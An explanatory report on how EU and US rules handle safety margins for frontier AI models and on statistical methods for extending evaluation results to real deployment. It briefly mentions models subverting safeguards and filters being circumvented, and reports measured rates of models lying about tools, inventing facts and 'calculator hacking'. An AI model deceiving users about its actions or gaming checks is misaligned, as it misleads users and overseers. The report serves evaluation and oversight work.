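Before release, a provider must define "systemic risk tiers" in a Safety and Security Framework. A tier is a measurable level of risk, defined mainly by what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider then applies its criteria "incorporating a safety margin", and under Measure 4.2 it may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

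The margin must be appropriate for the risk and take account of limitations, changes and uncertainty in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, the model's capabilities may improve after the assessment. Testers may have failed to elicit the model's full ability, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past. Someone may circumvent or deactivate the safeguards, or the model itself may subvert them.

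Suppose the water provider sets its next tier at eight of the ten stages, and the new model completes five on average. With the company's previous model, tools added after release were worth about one more stage. Outside experts have also managed to get up to 1.5 stages more out of earlier models than the company's own testers did. Adding both allowances gives

5 + 1 + 1.5 = 7.5

which is still below eight. If the outside experts had gained 2.5 stages, the total would be 8.5, and the provider would have to treat the model as if it had reached the tier and add the safeguards that its Framework prescribes there. The sum may count some of the error twice, since the experts may have done better partly because they had the new tools.

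Allowing for failed safeguards is harder in this scheme, because a filter changes how many attackers get the model's help, not how many stages the model can complete. If the filter stopped 98% of harmful requests in testing, the provider has to consider whether the risk would still be acceptable if it stopped only, say, 80% after a way around it had spread online. The provider therefore needs either a second margin in a different unit or an overall risk estimate that combines capability with the chance of getting past the filter. The chapter permits either and prescribes no formula.

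Providers also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET sees the requirement to set their criteria in advance as a protection, because it stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. A provider must finalise its Framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The protection is only partial, because the provider can update the Framework later if it records how and why in a changelog and shows the new version to the AI Office. A company could therefore raise its tier from eight stages to nine, although having to record the change is a deterrent.

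The EU's margin resembles the one in NIST's first draft more than the one in its second, because it lies between the assessed risk and the provider's own limit. NIST lets developers decide what the margin should cover, while the EU chapter lists what it must cover, including the past accuracy of similar assessments, which the US draft doesn't connect to the margin. A US developer faces no penalty under the guidance for leaving no margin, but an EU signatory has committed to leaving one and relies on that commitment to show that it complies with a law backed by fines. Neither text specifies how large the margin should be.

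### Justifying the margin in the model report

Before release, the provider must also write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. Under Measure 7.2, the report must give a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated", and describe how the provider decided to proceed. It must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

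For the water provider, one such condition might be that somebody gets the model through seven stages, which would use up most of the margin below the tier. Another might be that customers can run the model for ten hours at a time, when the tests stopped after two. A vague condition, such as "a significant change in the threat landscape", would be hard for the provider or the AI Office to act on. The chapter requires the tiers to be measurable, but not the conditions.

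Measure 7.3 requires much of the evidence a reader would need to judge the margin. The provider must explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, which shows how much of the case for release depends on the safeguards. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. A reader could notice from these samples, for instance, that the model kept failing at the third stage because of a software bug in the simulated network.

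The AI Office may receive the justification before this evidence. It normally receives the full report by the time the model goes on the market, but it can allow a provider acting in good faith to submit the report up to 15 business days late. The provider must then immediately send an interim report, which has to include the details required by Measure 7.2 but need not include the test results required by Measure 7.3. For up to three weeks, the Office could therefore have the provider's stated margin without being able to check it, while people were already using the model.

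Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update the report when it has reason to think that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include one of the stated conditions coming true, a serious incident, and a material change in how people use the model. Other grounds can include further training, new tools, more computation per answer, and developments that "materially undermine the external validity" of the evaluations. If researchers showed that models did far better on live networks than on isolated copies, the water provider would have to revise its report even though its own model had not changed.

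If the provider itself changes the model, it must complete the new assessment and report before offering the new version on the market. It must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

### Two cases with less evidence

A provider can skip part of this work if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions for each risk. First, the provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that adds no material risk. Third, the provider must know of no other difference or reason to think that the risk has materially increased.

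Because this comparison depends on cheap tests, the provider has to allow for measurement error and missing information with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". Suppose each model's score has a standard error of two points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points

If the two models get the same score, then based on the test alone, the new one is as likely as not to be more capable. To be 95% confident that the new model isn't more capable, we would need it to score about 4.7 points lower (1.645 × 2.8, rounded up). This margin accounts only for sampling error. A short quiz on network security won't show whether the new model is much better at using tools over several hours.

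The width of this margin matters because the provider of a qualifying model doesn't have to get an outside evaluation before release, give independent evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every risk, the provider also doesn't have to provide the six-monthly updates. These exemptions remove some of the checks most likely to reveal that the two models weren't similar.

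The reference model may have had little scrutiny. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's risk assessment, as long as the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later stops qualifying, the provider has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

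Providers may also have less evidence because they can't find an outside evaluator. Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluations unless the model is similarly safe or the provider searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody adequately qualified. A provider that finds nobody must account for the "potential additional uncertainty" when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

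In the water example, the company knows outsiders have obtained up to 1.5 stages more than its own staff. Without outsiders this time, it can't learn whether the gap has grown, so it might raise its allowance for the gap to two stages. That would bring the total to eight and leave no room below the tier. A company whose model had completed only two stages could make the same adjustment and still release its model. The rule therefore puts the most pressure on providers whose models are close to a limit, which is where an outside test would be most useful.

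The exception also depends on who counts as qualified. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their expertise and independence, which it discussed with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents its current views. Published scores would make it harder for a provider to say that no suitable evaluator existed, though too high a standard could reduce the number of evaluators who qualify.

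### Is the science of evaluation mature enough?

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues against mandatory external assessment. It calls evaluation science and standards "nascent", says that few experts can assess systemic risks at the level of the model, and notes that the criteria for judging whether an external test is valid are still being developed. For these reasons, it argues, a mandate would use up limited resources without clear benefit. It recommends making external assessment optional, and encouraging it only when a model poses additional risks, the provider lacks the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors are available.

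The submission also asked that providers assess only the model, leaving the products built on it to other parts of the AI Act, and that they test only in languages they claim to support. Limiting the languages could make tests less representative, since people may use a model in a language its provider doesn't officially support, and safeguards may work less well in that language.

The final chapter accommodates some of this. It makes an exception when a provider can't find an evaluator, and it lists a PhD as one of several indicative qualifications for a provider's own testers. It doesn't name any languages that providers must test in. But providers must still generally use outside evaluators, and they must consider the tools and software around a model, because these affect what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.

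The drafters come closest to a reply in the recitals at the start of the chapter, where they acknowledge that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge" and say that providers should help to improve them. They add that a provider that can show equal or better safety by more efficient means deserves recognition. They also invoke the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed with the available data, which makes immature science a reason for caution. The chairs also proposed regular reviews, for example every two years, so that the rules could keep up with the science.

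The drafters have the better argument about the safety margin, because unreliable tests leave a provider with more error to allow for, and the unreliability affects its internal tests as much as the external ones. The industry argument is stronger as an objection to the idea that compliance establishes safety. The chapter repeatedly requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", but a provider can meet that standard and still be badly wrong where even the best method predicts real use poorly. The size of the margin is then largely a matter of judgement, and an outside evaluator using the same weak methods may not improve it much.

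### How much can outsiders see?

Official explanations of the Code have so far dealt mostly with related topics. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk. At a July 2026 meeting with signatories, the AI Office explained how data on real use can complement pre-deployment evaluations, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such data could help a provider estimate how far off its past assessments were, and so how large a margin it needs.

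Participants at the same meeting discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which some companies might use to justify making a model more capable because a competitor has released something potentially unsafe. (AI 800-1 uses "marginal risk" in a different sense.) The AI Office said that companies should rely on these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Such a clause could weaken a margin's protection. If the water provider raised its limit from eight stages to nine because a rival's model had reached nine, it could keep the same margin of 2.5 stages and still accept a more dangerous model.

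The public may never see the safety margins that providers report to the AI Office. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has publicly described how its safety practices align with the Code. But Measure 10.2 requires a provider to publish a summary of a model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must give a high-level description of the risk assessment results and safeguards, and the provider may remove commercially sensitive information. The measure doesn't specifically require the summary to include the safety margin or the conditions under which the justification would lapse.

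Providers choose what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Martino Lena argues that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions, so even the AI Office sees too little. This is somewhat overstated for signatories, since Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. But the Office has to know what to ask for, and it still judges each company against criteria that the company wrote.

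That makes margins hard to compare. One provider may report a margin of three stages of a simulated attack and another a margin of 20 points on a benchmark, and those figures don't show which is more cautious. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds this problem in biological evaluations, where methods, baselines and reporting formats differ between providers. It also finds that evaluations have focused on the standard public version of a model and less consistently covered settings such as trusted-access programmes, which give selected users special access. If those users face fewer safeguards, a margin calculated for the public version doesn't apply to them.

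## How can test results be extended to conditions that were not tested?

Neither the US guidance nor the EU Code gives a formula for extending a test result to untested conditions. Statisticians have several, which combine test results with an assumption about how use will differ from testing. These formulas add no information about the untested conditions, so their conclusions can be no more reliable than the assumption. They also estimate only failure rates, so a developer needs a further model of how much harm each failure does to estimate risk.

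### Reweighting results to match the expected mix

If a model fails more often on some kinds of conversation than on others, its overall failure rate depends on the mix. A developer that has measured the rate for each kind can recalculate the average for a different mix, which statisticians call reweighting. With k kinds of conversation, let rᵢ be the failure rate on kind i in the test and qᵢ the share of that kind in use. Then

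estimated rate in use = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₖrₖ

In an invented example, a developer tests a chatbot on 8,000 conversations about coding and 2,000 about health. The chatbot fails in 8 of the coding conversations (0.1%) and 20 of the health ones (1%), so its overall failure rate in the test is 0.28%. The developer expects 40% of users' conversations to be about coding and 60% about health. Weighting each topic's failure rate by its expected share of use gives an estimated failure rate of 0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 1% = 0.64%, more than twice the test figure.

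The same calculation works by giving each test conversation a weight, its kind's share in use divided by its share in the test. Here a coding conversation counts half and a health conversation counts three times. The noise in the health results therefore counts three times as well. If nᵢ is the number of test conversations of kind i, the standard error of the estimate is

√(Σ qᵢ² rᵢ(1 − rᵢ) / nᵢ)

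This comes to about 0.13 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for the original mix, and gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.38% to 0.90%. A developer who foresaw the shift would have tested more health conversations.

Reweighting requires the developer to know how common each kind of conversation is in use and to have tested every kind that users will have. The failure rate within each kind must also be the same in the test as in use. Suppose clinicians wrote the test's health questions, while real users describe their symptoms vaguely and get a wrong answer 2% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 1.24%, so the reweighted estimate is wrong even though the developer used the correct mix. Dividing the conversations into narrower kinds reduces this error but leaves fewer test conversations of each kind.

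Research on individual prompts suggests that those kinds might have to be very narrow. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the same weighting to the possible answers to a single prompt, a technique called importance sampling. A harmful answer may turn up only once in 10,000 tries, so they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They sampled from the altered model, then multiplied each result by

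probability of the answer under the original model / probability under the altered model

The altered model must be able to produce every answer that the original can, just as a test must include every kind of conversation found in use. This method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The same study found that rewording a prompt, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Two questions that a developer puts in the same category can therefore have very different failure rates.

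### A bound when the mix is uncertain

A developer that can't predict the mix of conditions in deployment may still be willing to assume a limit on how much it differs from the mix in testing. That assumption gives an upper bound on the failure rate instead of an estimate.

Suppose, in another invented example, that a model has no failures in 10,000 independent test conversations. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which a clean run would still have a 5% chance:

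(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 conversations, the bound is about 0.03%. It applies only to conversations with the same mix as the test.

Now suppose that no kind of conversation is more than B times as common in use as in the test. Failures of each kind can then be at most B times as common too, so the overall rate can rise by at most that factor. If B is ten, the bound becomes 0.3%. The developer may also have missed some kinds altogether. Let ε be their share of use, and assume the worst, that every one of those conversations fails. With u as the upper bound from the test,

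rate in use ≤ B × u + ε

If 1% of use is of a kind never tested, the bound is 0.3% + 1%, or 1.3%.

The untested 1% now accounts for most of the bound. Testing ten times as many conversations without a failure would lower the bound only to 1.03%, whereas reducing the untested share to 0.1% would lower it to 0.4% without a larger test. The developer could also reach 0.4% by arguing that at most one in ten of the untested conversations would fail, but it would need some evidence for that from outside the test.

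The factor of ten also has to come from outside the test. Records of how people used an earlier model can suggest a value for common kinds of conversation, but not for uses that only the new model makes possible. The limit has to hold for narrow kinds of conversation as well as broad ones. Health questions as a whole might be three times as common in use as in the test, while questions about a newly approved drug are a hundred times as common. If the model tends to fail on questions about that drug, a factor of ten is too low.

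The starting figure of 0.03% may be too optimistic. If the developer made its 10,000 conversations by rewording 100 templates, and the model responds the same way to every version of a template, the test has only 100 independent results and the bound is about 3%. An automated grader that misses half of all failures doubles the bound. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' testing bodies, therefore tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

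### From several settings to a new one

Sometimes a developer can test a model in several real settings but not all. Suppose a model sorts patients' messages by urgency, and in five hypothetical clinics it gets 70%, 74%, 61%, 80% and 65% of them right. The mean is 70%, and the standard deviation, s, is about 7.4 percentage points.

There are two intervals the developer could report. A confidence interval gives a range for the average over all clinics like these, and a prediction interval gives a range for the score at one new clinic. For m settings with mean x̄, they are

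confidence interval: x̄ ± t × s / √m

prediction interval: x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/m)

The multiplier t depends on the number of settings. For five settings and a 95% interval, it is 2.78. The confidence interval is about 61 to 79, and the prediction interval is about 47 to 93.

The difference comes from the 1 under the square root, which accounts for how much the new clinic itself may differ from the average. Testing more clinics doesn't remove it. With 50 clinics and the same mean and spread, the confidence interval would shrink to about 68 to 72, but the prediction interval would still run from about 55 to 85.

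A company estimating how many messages its model will missort across hundreds of clinics needs the confidence interval, while the manager of one clinic needs the prediction interval. If a score below 60% is unsafe, then based on the five results, a new clinic has about a one-in-seven chance of an unsafe score, even though the confidence interval for the average lies entirely above 60%.

Both formulas assume that the five clinics are a random sample from the population that includes the new one, and that scores in that population roughly follow a bell curve. Results from five clinics in one city that volunteered for a trial are weak evidence about a children's hospital abroad. A bell curve also fits poorly when scores are close to 100%, and five results are too few to check the fit.

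Some of the spread may be chance. If each clinic supplied only 50 messages, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, most of the 7.4 observed. Statisticians separate sampling error from real differences between settings with a mixed-effects model, which includes a random term for each setting. US military testers face a similar problem because they can test a system on only a few days. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* (Medlin, Haman and colleagues, 2019) calls such models a standard technique for grouped data. According to a summary in Mobility Engineering Tech, the simplest version lets analysts account for day-to-day differences in performance and still generalize beyond the days they observed.

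### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

NIST has applied the same kind of model to benchmarks, where individual questions take the place of clinics. Its report AI 800-3, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one number. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. If πᵢ is the chance that the model answers question i correctly, then

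benchmark accuracy = (π₁ + π₂ + … + πₙ) / n

generalized accuracy = the average of π over the whole population of similar questions

Suppose a model answers the same 280 of 400 questions correctly every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%. If the 400 questions are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% interval for its generalized accuracy is about 65.5% to 74.5%, and rerunning the test on the same questions won't narrow it. A second model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly. Ten runs would establish both its benchmark accuracy and its generalized accuracy to within about 1.4 points, because the only variation comes from chance in its answers.

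The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n. According to NIST's announcement of the report, this gives an interval that is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, in which case the higher score may be due to chance in the choice of questions.

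Keller and colleagues analysed 22 models on three benchmarks with generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the chance that model j answers question i correctly follows

ln(πᵢⱼ / (1 − πᵢⱼ)) = abilityⱼ − difficultyᵢ

where the difficulties are random draws from a bell curve. When its assumptions hold, this approach gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages do. It also shows where the uncertainty comes from. On two sets of reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies, the models averaged roughly 83%. They were more consistent on each individual table question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. An evaluator with money for more testing would therefore gain relatively more from new questions in the first set and from repeated runs in the second.

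Generalized accuracy is not the same as accuracy in use, because it describes performance on questions similar to those in the benchmark, and these are not a random sample of what users ask. A confidence interval based on graduate-level science questions applies to more questions of that type, but not to a chemist who sends half a sentence and a blurred photograph of a label. The interval is also for an average, so it would be too narrow for predicting the score in a single new setting.

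NIST's January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, includes external validity, or whether results hold beyond the test conditions, among its principles for designing a test. The draft is mainly for the technical staff who run these benchmarks. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST also asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claiming more than a benchmark can support. NIST's list of updates showed no final version in early December 2026.

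The draft names two sources of variation, the randomness in a model's answers and the hypothetical sampling of test questions. It warns that an analysis may leave out others, such as the prompt format and the model's operating environment. These are among the factors most likely to change after release. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* builds on the draft and tells evaluators to match the conditions of use "as far as is practical", but it doesn't cover how to interpret the results.

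Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends measuring some of the omitted factors. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded instructions, changed data formats and introduced faults such as timeouts. Across 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, they found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only marginally. Agents often handled real infrastructure faults but failed when an instruction was reworded. The researchers asked NIST to recommend reporting worst-case outcomes and the severity of failures along with averages.

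Such tests replace part of an assumption with data. A developer could treat each wording or data format as a setting and calculate a prediction interval. But the researchers chose the variations, so the measured spread may be smaller or larger than the spread among users.

In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organizations asked for evidence beyond benchmarks in high-stakes areas such as housing and healthcare, through field testing, human review and monitoring after release. When NFHA tested how models recommend houses to buyers, manual checks of the raw data found invented content and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. The organizations also asked for separate results for each group protected by civil-rights law. These would also help with reweighting, because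 a single average isn't enough to calculate the failure rate for a different mix of users.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A developer may test a few thousand prompts and then release a model that receives billions. Even if both sets contain the same mix of prompts, the larger set will include some that are more dangerous than any in the test. Testing a single answer per prompt gives little warning of this. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The model responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

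Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a team mostly from Anthropic, developed a way to extrapolate from such near-misses. For each test prompt, they measure p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p and spreads out small probabilities. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

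ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is therefore

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

and converting it back gives a probability of exp(−exp(−Q(n))). The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three families of distributions, and for one of them, the Gumbel, the line is approximately straight.

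On this line, each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −ln p by the same factor. In the invented example below, the developer has tested 1,000 prompts and the factor is 0.75.

| How rare the prompt is | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

If users send 100,000 prompts, the developer should expect the most dangerous one to produce a harmful answer about one time in 50. That is roughly 20 times the rate for the most dangerous prompt in the test.

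Jones and colleagues tried the method on prompts that asked how to make ten chemical and nine biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts improved with more data, and 86% of those made from 900 prompts for 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

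The direction of the error matters for safety because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time and the simpler ones 72% of the time.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The longest forecasts covered a deployment about 1,000 times the size of the test. The team expects the method to work for billions of prompts, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

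The method also requires test prompts and real prompts to come from the same distribution. It extends a result from a few prompts to many of the same kind. The team acknowledges that attackers may adapt and that people may use a model in new settings.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examined what happens when the method's assumptions fail, and they trace the forecast's error to chance, a tail that isn't straight, and kinds of prompt that are missing from the test. Chance usually makes the forecast too high, a curved tail can make it too high or too low, and missing kinds of prompt make it too low. In their illustration, one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, but a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred. If the model's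 scores on ordinary prompts are unrelated to its scores on the rare ones, no formula applied to the ordinary prompts can predict the failures.

They then tested the forecasts on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, even though the "test" and "deployment" prompts came from a random split of a single set. A forecast can therefore be badly wrong even when the model's users have not changed.

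Their remedy is to train the model until its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, the squared error for a small model fell by a median factor of 3.3, which leaves the error itself a little over half as large. The training data has to include the rare kinds of prompt, so the remedy offers little protection against kinds nobody has anticipated.

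Other researchers estimate the rate of rare failures directly by making them happen more often in the test. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift their sampling towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure. Unlike Angell and colleagues, they do not need an altered model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats direct estimates and forecasts as complementary, because direct estimates can measure a particular rare event precisely, while forecasts are better for anticipating when failures will emerge at scale. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that direct estimation carries its own risk, since deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test.

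### What if the deployment distribution is unknown?

All of these methods use some information about the deployment distribution. A critic can object that this distribution isn't known for open-ended conversation, because people can type anything, their habits change, and a new model attracts uses that its predecessor never had. On this view, a developer that reports a failure rate of 0.64% is basing a precise number on a guess about how people will use the model.

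The objection is largely right about general-purpose chatbots. Research on rare failures tends to confirm it, because researchers have to choose a distribution of prompts before they can estimate a probability. For example, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of severe behaviour under an explicit "reference prompt distribution". The estimate can be accurate for that distribution but wrong for actual users. The objection is weaker for a narrow product, such as an assistant that only changes hotel bookings, because the developer can list most of what customers will ask.

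Even for a chatbot, though, the methods still support conditional conclusions. In the coding and health example, if h is the share of health conversations, the failure rate is

0.1% + 0.9% × h

The developer doesn't know h, but the failure rate must lie between 0.1% and 1% as long as users stay with those two kinds of conversation and the rates within each kind hold. Mukundan and colleagues, writing about AI systems that judge people, argue that when the evidence supports only a range of values, an institution should ask whether its action would be justified throughout that range. If the developer can accept a failure rate of 2%, the mix doesn't affect the decision. If its limit is 0.5%, the release is acceptable only while health makes up less than about 44% of use. The developer can check that share after release. The EU Code tells providers to state the conditions under which their justification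 would no longer hold, and health use reaching that level would be a usable example.

The bound for limited shift can also be used to calculate how much shift is tolerable for a given limit on the failure rate. With no failures in 10,000 conversations and a limit of 0.5%, the developer can tolerate a shift of up to about 17 times if it has tested every kind of conversation. If it allows for a shift of ten times, at most 0.2% of use can be of an untested kind. The calculation can't show whether the real figures are that low, but reviewers can use it to see what they would have to believe to approve the release.

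Extending a bad test result to untested conditions takes weaker assumptions than extending a good one, because a reassuring forecast depends on getting the whole distribution of prompts right. If health conversations fail 1% of the time and make up at least a tenth of use, the overall failure rate is at least 0.1%, whatever the failure rate in other conversations. Similarly, if an extreme-value forecast predicts an unacceptable failure among prompts that people are known to send, the developer has reason to act without knowing what else they will send.

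A prediction interval is weakened most when the population of settings is unknown, because its 95% probability applies only to settings drawn from that population. The five clinic scores still show that performance can differ by 19 points between real settings, enough to reject the claim that the model scores about 70% everywhere. To learn how the model performs at a clinic unlike those five, the developer would have to test it there.

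## Can replayed user conversations predict behaviour after release?

A developer that already has a chatbot in use can draw on records of what people asked it to predict what they will ask the next one. In deployment simulation, the developer replays recorded conversations with the unreleased model and counts how often its replies go wrong. The main study of this method, OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often GPT-5-series models would misbehave in ChatGPT and compared the forecasts with real use.

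### The five steps

Suppose that months ago someone asked ChatGPT for museums in Lisbon, got a list, and then asked which ones open on Mondays. In a simulation, the new model receives the conversation through the question about Mondays and writes its own answer to replace the old model's.

The developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations, keeping everything that came before each message and deleting everything after it. The new model then writes one reply to each message, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.

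In the fourth step, the developer adds any new kinds of failure to its list, finalizes the instructions for an AI grader for each kind, and uses the share of replies that the graders flag as its forecast. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and checks how close the forecast was.

Since the sample is random, each kind of conversation appears about as often as it did in recent use, and the developer doesn't need to reweight the results. Let r(X → Y) be the failure rate when model X answers conversations recorded with model Y, and r(X) the rate when people use X itself. The method assumes that

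r(X → Y) ≈ r(X)

The new model writes only the last reply, so the list of museums in the Lisbon conversation still comes from the old model. With a different list, the user might have asked a different question. In preliminary experiments, the team found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

### Three releases and 20 kinds of failure

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team could therefore forecast the behaviour of three releases, each from conversations with the previous model.

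It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content or conversations, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the other nine involve misleading the user, for example by making up a tool's output. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies.

The team compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. The first used OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" test, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and covers nine of the content categories. To turn its scores into rates, the team fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models, which is very little data for a forecast. The second method was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

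### Did the forecasts get the direction right?

Across all three releases, there were 13 cases in which a content category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the adversarial prompts did so in 7. The simulation was wrong about sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it forecast a fall from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 replies but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

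Three of the adversarial test's six misses concern extremist content. Its prompts produced no such failures in any model, so it predicted no change, which the team counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 changes and the adversarial test on 7 of 10. Among the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right on 8 and the adversarial test on 9.

Before release, a developer sees only the forecast, so it needs to know how often a large forecast change is in the right direction. This can be calculated from the rates in the study's appendix. The simulation forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and the direction was right in ten of those. Both errors were for GPT-5.2. In one, the simulation forecast that help with violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half, but it rose by about a quarter.

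### How close were the predicted rates?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures forecast error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller, so a forecast of 10 has an error factor of 2 if the real rate is 5 or 20. The median factor was 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that separates the common kinds from the rare ones will have one. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast. The median error is a factor of about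 1.5 for both methods, and the worst is a factor of about 21 for the simulation and 5 for the reused rates.

The team's formal test for GPT-5.4 gave a similar result. It scored each forecast p against the observed share of bad replies, f, using

loss = −[f ln p + (1 − f) ln(1 − p)]

The simulation had a lower (better) loss than the assumption of unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if each category were equally likely to favour either method, the simulation would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time.

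This score depends mostly on common failures. Three categories largely decide it:

| Failure, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost all of the increase in lying about tools, but did badly on the other two. It was also more accurate than the carried-over rate for extremist content, but because such content is rare, that improvement counts only about a seventieth as much as the improvement for lying about tools. A developer that cares more about severe failures than common ones would have to weight the categories differently.

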